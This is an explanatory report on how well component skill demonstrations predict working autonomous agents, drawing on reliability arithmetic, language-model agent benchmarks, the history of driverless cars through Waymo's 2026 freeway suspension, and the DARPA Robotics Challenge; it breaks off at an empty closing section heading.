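# Do component demonstrations predict working autonomous agents?

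## What it means for parts to predict the whole

An autonomous agent does a job by combining many skills. A household robot that clears a table has to find a cup, walk to it, grasp it, carry it and set it down. A program that pays an invoice has to log in, read the document, fill in a form and confirm that the payment went through. Developers often demonstrate such skills one at a time, long before any machine does the whole job unaided. Buyers, regulators and forecasters then have to judge how much they can infer from these demonstrations about a finished agent.

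A small change in conditions can spoil a skill. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that their humanoid's settings stayed stable through long testing on a replica course but needed changes at the 2015 finals of that disaster-response contest, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time.

A *component capability* is a skill shown on its own, such as grasping an object or calling a software tool correctly. An *integrated capability* is a whole job done from start to finish with all the needed skills working together. Establishing one requires an *end-to-end test*, which runs the complete system through the whole job under realistic conditions. The *integration gap* is the difference, at a given time, between the success expected from the parts and the success of the whole. The *integration lag* is the time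 from when the parts are demonstrated to when the whole system works to a stated standard.

In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026), a robot stepped through a half-open door in 91% of simulated trials and walked to a named object in 98%. If neither skill affected the other, the robot should succeed at both in turn 0.91 × 0.98 = 89% of the time. It succeeded 71% of the time, so the gap is 18 percentage points. The gap is negative when the whole does better than its parts suggested.

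### Which system, how well, and when

A component result might support a forecast about ranking (the robot that grasps best will also do the whole job best), success rate (a robot will finish the job in a given percentage of attempts), or date (some robot will do the job to a stated standard by a given year). Evidence for one kind of forecast is not evidence for the others.

Ranking is perhaps the easiest thing to get roughly right. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on office-style jobs that required sending requests to simulated web services. The jobs ranged from single subtasks to chains of 20. The four weakest models on single subtasks were also the four weakest on the longest chains, one of them in a tie. The order of the stronger models changed considerably. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from first on single subtasks, with 96.5%, to twelfth on the 20-subtask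 chains, with 60%, while GPT-5.5 rose from eighth to first. Most of this reshuffling may be noise, because the uncertainty ranges on the long chains all overlap. Even so, the single-subtask results are little help in choosing between two good models.

Choosing the best component for every role does not reliably produce the best system. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "Best of Breed" diagnostic system that produced poor diagnoses even though its components scored well.

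A prediction can get the ranking of models right and still be wrong about how often they succeed. Wan and colleagues tested models on 226 chains, 18 of which no model completed. Including those 18 lowers the average success rate on chains from 83.7% to 77.0% but doesn't change the models' ranking, because every model fails them.

Predicting a date requires knowing how fast the whole improves, which neither a ranking nor a level shows. Progress on the parts is a poor substitute for that rate. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, let AI coding agents rewrite the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds, with physical tests for each change. Accepted changes and newly installed models kept accumulating, but the robot never completed the target job of putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. A forecaster who plotted the accepted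 changes would have seen a rising line and might well have used it to predict a date for success.

### The arithmetic of a chain

The usual starting point for predicting a system's level of reliability is the series model from reliability engineering. NIST's handbook page *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* explains that this model assumes components fail independently and the system fails as soon as one component does. Under these assumptions, if each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

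If an agent needs eight skills, and each works 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole agent works 66% of the time. At 90% each, it works 43% of the time. If a task takes a hundred steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the agent completes the task 37% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At 99% accuracy per step, an agent can complete about 69 steps before its chance of an error-free run falls to one half. At 99.9%, it can complete about 690. An improvement that looks trivial when testing a single step can therefore make the feasible task about ten times as long.

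Even a component demonstration that would satisfy nearly any audience gives almost no information about how often a long job will succeed. Suppose a robot grasps an object in 100 trials out of 100. At the usual 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate a job of 100 grasps would succeed only about 5% of the time. The same record is also compatible with a robot that never fails, so the job's success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

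An agent that can recover from mistakes can be much more likely to complete a task. Suppose each step succeeds on the first attempt 95% of the time, and the agent repairs 80% of the failures. Of every hundred attempts at a step, five fail at first and the agent repairs four of them, so the step succeeds 99 times. Eight such steps all succeed 92% of the time, up from 66% without repair, even though first attempts are no more reliable. In general, if *p* is the first-attempt success rate of a step and *r* is the share of failures that the agent repairs, the step's effective success rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

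Recovering from errors is a separate skill, and a test that stops at the first failure doesn't measure it. The agent has to notice the error, have time to try again, and make a repair that works. The error also has to be reversible, unlike dropping a glass. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, records a run in which the agent entered a bill with the wrong date, recognised the mistake, tried to correct it and moved on without checking that the correction had worked. Agents in that test passed between 23% and 44% of the intermediate checkpoints and completed fewer than 4% of the jobs.

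The product also determines how much an improvement to one part helps. As Wang points out, a better grasp helps only in runs that reach the grasp and then complete every later step. More than half of the fridge runs failed at the first of roughly fifteen steps, and almost none got past the fourth. Grasping improved, and the improvement held up on unseen scenes, but no job was completed in the next five rounds. The same improvement might have mattered a lot if it had come after the early steps were fixed.

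### Why real systems depart from the product

One version of the product rule does not require the steps to be independent. Wang multiplies the probability of each step *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*, and that product equals the success rate of the whole by definition. But component tests measure the success rate of each skill alone, in conditions that the tester arranged, and those rates can differ from the ones that hold inside a working chain.

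Assembly might leave every skill's success rate unchanged and affect only which failures coincide. In that case, the whole built from the eight skills at 95% succeeds 95% of the time if the skills always fail in the same runs, and 60% of the time if no two ever fail in the same run. Independent failures give 66%, so correlation can raise the success rate by up to 29 points but lower it by at most 6. TU Delft's *System Reliability* textbook states more generally that positive dependence lowers the failure probability of a series system.

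Language-model agents show something like this. Wan and colleagues multiplied each model's success rates on separate subtasks and compared the product with its actual success rate on chains of those subtasks. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were both 84%. For chains of twenty, the predicted rate was 41% and the actual rate was 74%, excluding the worlds that contained most of the chains no model could complete. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, because the grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps that something later depended on. The other likely cause is that a model able to handle the start of a job tends to handle the rest of it.

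Repeated attempts at the same task also show that failures cluster on particular tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian of runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

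The effect reverses for backups, which help less when they fail on the same cases. Two detectors that each miss 5% of obstacles will both miss one in 400 if their errors are independent, but one in 20 if they miss the same obstacles. Recovery depends on this kind of backup. If an agent checks its work with the same faulty understanding that produced the error, it will catch fewer than 80% of its failures, and the success rate will fall from the 92% calculated above towards 66%.

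Correlation cannot explain the humanoid at the door, though. With skills at 91% and 98%, even the least favourable pattern of failures leaves the pair at 89%, and the robot managed 71%. The skills themselves must have become less reliable when joined, and Hu and colleagues found that they had: inside the chain, the robot got through the door 85% of the time, and having done so it reached the object 83% of the time. The reason is mundane. The door stood at different angles in different scenes, so the robot came out facing different ways, sometimes with its target out of view. The isolated test had never started the walk from there. (On the physical robot the same chain succeeded in all ten trials, which is too few, in a single environment, to say much.)

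Parts also share power, time and memory. A robot arm that lifts well on mains electricity may slow down when it shares a battery with the legs and the computer. Timing mattered for the same humanoid, whose planner has to compute the next movement while the body is still carrying out the last one. The robot sat down on a chair in 84% of simulated trials with a method that makes each new plan continue smoothly from the old one, and in 24% without that method.

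In a language model, the shared resource is often the record of its own work. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list. Most models made almost no errors at the first step, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record, accuracy on later steps dropped further. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, so it is not inherent to long tasks.

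Mismatched interfaces are harder to spot, because each part may pass its own test. Wang's robot used one model that could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. A second model accepted the phrase "the top shelf" but returned blurred regions across several shelves. The coding agents tried to use geometry to find the top shelf, but the skill still failed after growing to 33 adjustable thresholds in about three thousand lines of code. A vision-language model, which interprets the image as a whole, picked out the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The original parts list had left out the skill that mattered, so adding up the skills on it would not have predicted the failure.

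Such failures also occur outside robotics. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in working AI systems into 23 kinds of failure, based on the boundary between components where each arose. A fault may also cause a failure later in the task. For example, a robot that parks badly will fail two steps later, when its arm cannot reach. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, compares the problem with ordinary software testing, where a test of the assembled program reflects real use better than component tests do but does not identify the broken component. Component tests therefore remain useful for finding what to fix, even when they predict the performance of the whole system poorly.

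Finally, one part can correct another's errors. The humanoid's movement controller receives depth images, so it can adjust when the planner misjudges the position of a seat. Without those images, the humanoid's success rate at sitting down falls from 84% to 74%. A test of the planner alone would count errors that the finished robot corrects. Luck can also make up for a part's error. In Wang's experiment, the robot sometimes got an object into the sink, but mostly because its gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in.

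### Where a lag begins and ends

The length of an integration lag depends on the start and end dates chosen, and that choice can affect it more than the technology does. The lag could start when a laboratory first films one of the skills, when someone has demonstrated all of them, or when someone has demonstrated them at a stated success rate. Starting from the last missing skill seems fairest, but developers may discover what was missing only when they try to assemble the whole system, as the fridge robot shows.

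The end point is also uncertain, because it depends on the goal. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) follows one team, IHMC, from a robot that could do eight tasks in an hour under close remote control, around 2015, to one that passes through doors and sorts objects automatically in 2026. The lag is about eleven years if the goal is to do those two things automatically, but this evidence doesn't show a robot doing the original eight tasks without an operator.

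What counts as a working agent also depends on how reliable it must be. The robot system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) succeeded at least once on 88 of 100 tasks, but in all ten attempts on only 11. Whether it "can do" most of the tasks depends on whether the standard is one success or ten out of ten.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, estimated how many years software agents would take to move from 50% reliability to higher levels. He assumed that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task and that their time horizon, the length of task they complete at a given success rate, doubles every seven months. On those assumptions, for tasks of any given length, agents reach 90% reliability about two years after they reach 50%, and 99% about two years after that.

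In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord drops his earlier assumption of a constant failure rate and accepts that failure becomes less likely as a task proceeds. He notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths for 99% success that differ by a factor of twenty. If the task length agents can handle doubles every seven months, that difference alone amounts to two and a half years. Zhao shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Requiring higher reliability still means a later date, but the number of years is too uncertain to rely on.

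Slow adoption is a separate delay that begins once the integration lag ends. For example, a hospital may not use a robot that can already do its deliveries to the required standard, because of the price, the insurance or its porters' objections. If the robot drives well along corridors but cannot call the lift, the delay is still integration, because riding the lift is part of the job. Either delay could explain low sales, and only an end-to-end test in the hospital would tell them apart.

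## Driverless cars, from 1995 highway runs to robotaxis

Driving is the longest-running case of the gap between component demonstrations and working autonomous agents. Cars steered themselves along public highways in the 1990s, but the public could not hail a driverless car until 2020.

### Two highway drives in 1995

In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in NavLab 5, a converted minivan. The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Its steering program, RALPH, found the centre of the lane in video images using lane markings, road edges, ruts, discoloured strips and the position of the car ahead. The researchers sometimes had to take the wheel because of low sun, shadows or new asphalt without markings.

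The van controlled only its steering. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, as *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, notes in a parenthesis. Freeman (2017), in *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, wrote that the van had navigated itself without intervention from a human driver for 98% of the journey, which presents a result about steering as a result about driving.

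Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich had automated more of the driving. *Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites* records that in October 1994 the group demonstrated autonomous driving near Paris at up to 130 km/h, in public three-lane traffic with a guest on board. In November 1995 the group's car VaMP drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The project's own account, *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, reports that the car controlled both steering and speed for more than 1,600 km. VaMP also made over 400 lane changes, but the safety driver had to trigger each one because the car could not detect traffic behind it. At the top speed of 180 km/h, the safety driver also had to watch for distant obstacles.

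The longest distance VaMP drove without interruption was about 160 km (100 miles). Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. That is more than 2,600 times VaMP's distance, although the two figures don't measure the same thing, because most of the interruptions in 1995 would presumably not have ended in an injury if the safety driver had done nothing. The share of miles driven automatically doesn't show this gap.

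That share is also a poor measure of progress. In early 2015, a car fitted out by the supplier Delphi travelled about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and drove itself for 99% of the way. That was about one percentage point higher than the 1995 figure, although the 2015 figure covers more of the driving than just steering. A forecaster who looked only at the percentage would have thought the technology was nearly finished in both years.

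### The DARPA races

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could drive a 142-mile desert course fastest with nobody aboard and no remote control. The race was an end-to-end test, and teams could not rehearse the route because they received its coordinates shortly before the start. Fifteen vehicles qualified and none finished. The best of them, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, covered a little over seven miles before it slid off the edge of a hairpin bend and got stuck. Another vehicle stopped on a hill with its engine running because its controller did not apply enough throttle to climb.

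DARPA held the race again in October 2005, 19 months after the first, over 132 miles. Of the 23 vehicles, five finished and 22 got further than Sandstorm, the best entry, had in 2004. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. A bad end-to-end result can mislead a forecaster about dates as much as a good demonstration can. Sandstorm had covered only 5% of the course, so a forecaster in 2004 could reasonably have guessed that a finish was many years away.

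Lasers, cameras and GPS were available to teams in both years. Much of the difference lay in software and testing, and the Stanford team put a lot of its effort into how the components worked together. Stanley's lasers swept the ground ahead, and its software combined successive sweeps into a map using estimates of the car's position and tilt. A small error in the estimated tilt put flat ground at the wrong height, so the map showed a wall on open road. Even when the laser and the tilt estimate were each accurate by ordinary standards, combining them could produce phantom obstacles.

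To reduce the effect of this error, the team modeled how it grows with the time between sweeps, and required stronger evidence of an obstacle when the sweeps were further apart. The team set the thresholds using recordings of a person driving, and counted any ground the wheels had crossed as drivable. The software also learned what safe ground looked like from nearby ground that the lasers had found safe, and searched the camera image for similar ground further ahead. This let Stanley drive faster than the range of its lasers alone would have allowed.

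Carnegie Mellon's team entered two vehicles after long test runs in the Nevada desert, and its staff spent the two hours before the race planning the route in detail from maps and aerial images. One vehicle, H1ghlander, led until its engine began to lose power, and it finished third. Twelve years later, former team members traced the power loss to a faulty electronic filter in the engine. The fault may have decided the winner, but comparing the cars' driving skills would not have revealed it.

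The Urban Challenge of November 2007 moved the contest to a disused air base in California. Cars had to obey traffic law, park, merge and take turns at junctions, among other robots and cars with human drivers. Eleven started and six finished, with Carnegie Mellon's Boss in first place. Before Boss set off, a giant video screen near the start line interfered with its GPS reception. Later in the day the cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. The two teams investigated together and found several causes. Their software had difficulty recognising slow-moving vehicles, did not predict what the other car was about to do, and gave too much weight to staying in lane over keeping clear of another vehicle.

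Six cars had completed a whole driving job on the base. But the base had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights, so the job included less than a taxi driver's does.

### From the races to paid rides

Google hired several veterans of the races and started its self-driving car project, the future Waymo, in 2009. One of the project's first goals was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel touching the controls, and the team did so within about two years. Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee still behind the wheel. In 2020, it opened a service there to the general public without an employee behind the wheel. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study, dates the later launches to 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in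 Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin.

Developers spent some of the decade between the hundred-mile routes and the Phoenix service working on events that a test driver rarely meets and collecting evidence that the car could cope with them. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes that cause a serious injury or death per million miles. By the same arithmetic as for the robot with 100 perfect grasps, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it does better. That would take a hundred cars, each driving 100 miles a day, almost four years.

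Even then, the result would apply to software that engineers had been changing all along. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, raises this objection to Waymo's present record in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He says the cars that drove many of the recorded miles may differ from the cars now on the road. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument built on test results and a description of the system, rather than on crash counts. After the release, it uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

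Maps made driving easier to automate but limited the cars to areas that had been mapped. RALPH had no map, and the 1995 van used GPS only to calculate its speed. Cars of the 2010s followed detailed digital maps of the road. A car with such a map has less to work out for itself, but its operator has to prepare each new area, and the map is least useful where a lane has just closed.

The companies also kept people in the system. Remote staff can step in when a Waymo car runs into difficulty, and Reimer prefers the term highly automated driving, with "a lot of human components behind the scenes". Waymo's safety record is therefore an end-to-end result for the cars and their support staff, and does not show how the cars would perform without that staff.

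Regulation probably explains less of the delay than the other causes, at least for the first service. Arizona's governor invited companies to test there in 2015 and imposed few conditions, yet the first service, in Phoenix, did not start until 2020. Regulation has had more effect on what outsiders can learn. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required crash reports since 2021. Neither requires companies to report how many miles their cars drove without a human driver. Waymo publishes that figure voluntarily and its competitors do not, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate their crash rates.

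### How long the lag was

The table shows the integration lag from three starting points to two end points. The first end point is when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, and the second is November 2025, when it began driverless freeway trips for passengers in California.

| Starting point | Years to public rides (2020) | Years to freeway rides (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A van steers itself across the United States (1995) | 25 | 30 |
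| Six cars finish the Urban Challenge (2007) | 13 | 18 |
| Google starts its project (2009) | 11 | 16 |

The 2007 date is the most defensible for city rides. Several complete systems drove in traffic that year, though without pedestrians, while the cars of 1995 lacked too many skills to count as a full set of parts. The 2009 date reflects only one organisation's effort and leaves out its engineers' earlier work.

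Engineers demonstrated highway driving on a large scale before any other driving skill, but it was one of the last that Waymo sold. Highways make lane-keeping easier because they have no crossings and all the traffic goes the same way, but they make uncertainty harder to handle. On a city street, a car can often slow down or stop while its software works out what to do, whereas stopping on a highway is itself dangerous, and the car covers about 30 metres every second.

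All of these lags come from a company that succeeded. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, about fourteen months after one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, so Cruise's lag has no end date. Someone in 2007 forecasting when *any* team would run a taxi service could have used an estimate of 13 years, but the right forecast for a particular team would have been longer and included a good chance that the team would never run one.

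### What people forecast

Around the time of the 1995 drive, Pomerleau's team predicted fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. In July 2015, Pomerleau thought this "wasn't that far off" and expected commercially available autonomous vehicles in another five or ten years. The Phoenix service opened about five years later. His 2015 forecast was less accurate if "commercially available" means that a private buyer can own the car, because the automated systems widely on sale in 2026 still require a driver to watch the road. IIHS calls vehicles that need less supervision "very rare".

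Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public around Phoenix, at first with an employee at the wheel. Brin's prediction was right if supervised rides count, but rides with nobody in the driver's seat came about three years later than he predicted.

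Elon Musk's October 2016 forecast was more specific. He expected a Tesla to drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls, but Tesla did not do it. The target was close to what earlier demonstrations had achieved. Delphi's car had already driven itself for 99% of a coast-to-coast trip, so Musk's forecast added only the last 1%, in one trip on a route Tesla could choose.

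Three forecasts picked in hindsight can't show who is good at forecasting. Whether a forecast counts as right also depends heavily on wording, and two of these three change from right to wrong with the definition of the finished product. The experts whom Freeman consulted in 2017 were more reliable when they explained why the success of 1995 had not led to widespread use of driverless cars. The technology was neither good enough nor affordable enough.

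Extrapolating from past growth remained risky after the first service opened. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* predicted that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026, Sataua put the number at more than half a million.

### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo now runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. The company adjusted the human rate to account for where in each city its cars drive most and for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

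IIHS independently reached a similar result from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers excluded incidents too trivial for a human driver to have reported, such as scraping the underside of the car while entering a car park. They found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The second figure was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 4% higher than the human rate.

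The integration lag has therefore ended if the standard is injuries on city streets. But Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where the company is now having trouble, so the 82% figure doesn't directly measure its performance there.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market. The company says there were no injuries or collisions.

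It was the second suspension of the year. Waymo had found six cases in April of cars driving past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, and seven more in May in active zones around San Francisco, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The company withdrew from freeways, changed its software and returned over the summer. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman said the November incidents came after those corrective actions, and the department based its order on the repeated incursions.

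### A missing part or a bad connection

Two faults led to the recall that followed the spring incidents. According to Quartz (2026), citing NHTSA's disclosure, a car could enter a closed zone because it missed the closure signs or because its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Missing a sign is a component fault, which a test of sign recognition alone could have exposed if it included enough photographs of ramp closures. The second fault is one of integration. The car has to rank avoiding hazards against respecting a closure when the two conflict, and testing either skill separately would never present that conflict. The MIT and Cornell teams had found a similar wrong weighting in 2007.

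Two other recalls suggest problems with integration. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses with flashing lights, then drove on before the lights had gone off. The cars had evidently recognised the buses, since they stopped for them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a flooded higher-speed road might slow down but not stop after detecting water it could not safely cross. A test of detection alone would have recorded a success in both cases.

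The classification depends partly on how finely one divides the job. If "work out that this road is closed" is a single skill, Waymo's cars lacked a component, and all 13 spring incidents are evidence of it. If the skill consists of reading signs, noticing cones and deciding what takes priority, some of the incidents are failures to combine skills that the cars had. For a forecaster, the label matters less than whether anyone had identified the problem beforehand. The VaMP team had, in a limited form. Its list of needed improvements after the 1995 drive included colour vision, which it called essential at construction sites, where yellow lines run beside the usual white ones. The team's main conclusion was that the next system should be able to detect its own errors at every level, from picking out features in the image to deciding what to do. The 1995 list of faults was a better guide to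 the problems of 2026 than the distance driven, although recognising a full closure is harder than telling yellow paint from white, and cars have long had colour cameras.

Before the cars return to freeways, the California department wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which means testing detection and response together. Meanwhile, Waymo can keep its service running by limiting where and when the cars drive. As an interim fix for the flooding problem, it tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. It dealt with the construction zones by leaving the freeway. Both steps make passengers safer, but they also remove some of the hardest miles from the record, so the crash rate could improve without the cars driving any better.

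## The DARPA Robotics Challenge and humanoid robots since

DARPA's vehicle races tested a single complicated job, driving. Its later Robotics Challenge, inspired by the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, required robots to do several unrelated jobs in a row. They had to drive, walk, open doors and use tools, as they might in a rescue somewhere too dangerous for people.

### From single tasks to a whole course

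At the trials in December 2013, 16 teams attempted the tasks one at a time. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, teams had half an hour for each task and could reset the robot between tasks, and the robots drew power through a cable and stayed in constant contact with their operators. These were close to component tests, and most of the robots did badly. Three teams scored nothing, only four scored any points for driving, and only three earned more than half the available points.

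The finals, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015, combined the tasks into a single one-hour run. Each robot had to drive a utility vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task such as flipping a switch, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. The organisers had also removed the safety ropes, power cables and steady communications, according to MIT News' *MIT team places sixth at international DARPA Robotics Challenge*. The operators worked remotely, and their connection to the robot failed for 30 to 45 seconds at a time, leaving only a very slow link.

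Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. Carnegie Mellon University gives their times as 44 minutes 28 seconds for KAIST of South Korea, 50:26 for IHMC of Florida and 55:15 for its own team, Tartan Rescue. Every team had one run on each of two days, and these three each completed the course on only one day. In total, three runs out of at most 46 were complete, or about 7%.

The trials predicted the ranking of the stronger teams fairly well. IHMC and Tartan Rescue came second and third in both the trials and the finals, and MIT went from fourth to sixth. But the trials gave little hint that KAIST would win the finals. Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* lists KAIST as tied for ninth in 2013 with 8 points, against 27 for the leader, Schaft. Schaft did not compete in the finals.

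The integration lag from the trials to the first complete run was only 18 months, compared with 13 years from the Urban Challenge to public robotaxi rides. But the standard was much lower, because the robot had to succeed only once and people were directing it. No humanoid has yet done the whole course without an operator, so the lag by that standard is at least eleven years and still growing.

### Where the failures came from

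Teams had practised most of the tasks separately, often on replicas of the course, but some had never tried all of them at full scale. WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, climbed the full stairs for the first time at the finals, because its safety-rope rig at home was too low. WPI-CMU and IHMC skipped most tasks at the official rehearsal, where the rules banned safety ropes. WPI-CMU feared that a fall would wreck its robot.

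Atkeson and colleagues, members of the WPI-CMU team, asked the teams afterwards what had gone wrong. The table groups the main answers by where each problem began.

| Origin | Failures |
|---|---|
| Part | IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had to replace faulty forearms during the finals. Motors overheated on several robots. |
| Connection | WPI-CMU's method for the drill needed two working forearms at once. Battery power may also have upset its settings. |
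| Operator | All of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a physical rescue, a long delay or a failed task. |
| Environment | A drill bit slightly longer than the one KAIST had practised with caused problems. Friction varied for Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP. Communications failed where the organisers had scheduled full contact. |

Some failures fit more than one row. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, despite extensive testing in simulation and on real robots in replica courses. A bug in one program is a fault in a part, but these bugs had survived tests of the individual tasks, so a combination of conditions that the rehearsals had not produced probably triggered them. Lost communications also fit more than one row. CHIMP crashed the car after losing contact with its operators, and Atkeson and colleagues point out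 that it could easily have stopped by itself. The outage was external, but the crash also happened because the robot had no instructions for an outage.

The drill task shows how a team can make each step more reliable but the whole task less reliable. WPI-CMU held the drill with both hands because this worked better than one hand when both forearms worked, which was rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each forearm works 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both work 49% of the time, so a two-handed method that succeeds 95% of the time when both work would succeed 47% of the time overall. At least one works 91% of the time, so a method that can use either hand and succeeds 70% of the time when one is available would succeed 64% of the time overall. The team later called using both hands a huge mistake. IHMC used one hand and succeeded at the drill task on both days.

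Component demonstrations can also show a skill that the job doesn't need. MIT released a video of its robot standing on one foot in a vehicle while people shook it. WPI-CMU's robot got out of the car by leaning on it as much as possible, and succeeded in all four attempts at the finals site, two of them outside the scored runs. MIT's robot broke its right arm getting out of the car on the first day. MIT had also developed working software that made the robot take a recovery step or brace against nearby surfaces when it lost its balance. The team switched it off for this task, where a fall was more likely than in most others, because the robot could not judge its position relative to the car well enough.

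The operators were perhaps the least tested component. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but hurrying led operators to make mistakes. Untimed practice would not have measured this effect. Better software could make operators more reliable. For example, IHMC's robot sounded a warning when its balance drifted by about 2 cm and stopped its arms automatically at 4 cm, so its operators no longer had to check every arm movement repeatedly for collisions.

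### Stopping before the fall

WPI-CMU's strategy was to go slowly, detect problems early and stop so that a person could fix them. The team scored 14 of 16 possible points over its two runs. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that it was the only team that attempted every task without a fall or a physical rescue on either day.

The team's software checked for a fall by calculating the robot's *capture point*, the spot on the floor where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. In a simple model of balance, this spot is at *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*), where *c* is the point directly below the robot's centre of mass, *v* and *z* are the centre of mass's horizontal velocity and height, and *g* is gravitational acceleration. A steady horizontal push of force *f* on a robot of mass *m* shifts the spot by a further *fz*/(*mg*).

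If a 180 kg robot, about as heavy as the contest's Atlas humanoids, has its centre of mass one metre up and drifts at 10 cm per second, its capture point moves about 3 cm. A steady push of 60 newtons, the weight of a 6 kg bag, moves it about 3 cm more. When the capture point, corrected for such pushes, came too close to the edge of the area under and between the feet, the software cancelled the arm movement and froze the robot's pose, while the balance controller kept running.

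During the drill task on the second day, the right forearm failed as the cut began, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator recovered it. On the first day, the robot had put a foot down across two cinder blocks instead of squarely on one. The operators spotted the problem, stopped the robot and worked out a way to continue. In terms of the earlier formula for recovery, the team had raised *r*, the share of failures that the system repairs, but people did much of that repair.

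The trade-off was slower walking on the course, where the robot took a 40 cm step every four seconds, or 10 cm per second, although it could walk reliably at about 40 cm per second. A test of walking alone would have overestimated its speed on the course by a factor of about four. The first run finished only about 30 seconds before the time limit.

Fourteen points out of 16 is a success rate of 87.5% per task. If that rate applied to every task independently, the robot would complete all eight about 34% of the time. This estimate is probably too high, because both failures came at the drill task, one from an error in the program's design and the other from the broken forearm. The team had seldom been able to practise this task with both forearms working. The average score was a poor guide to the robot's chance of a complete run, which depended mostly on the drill task, the one the team had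 tested least.

### Limits of the evidence

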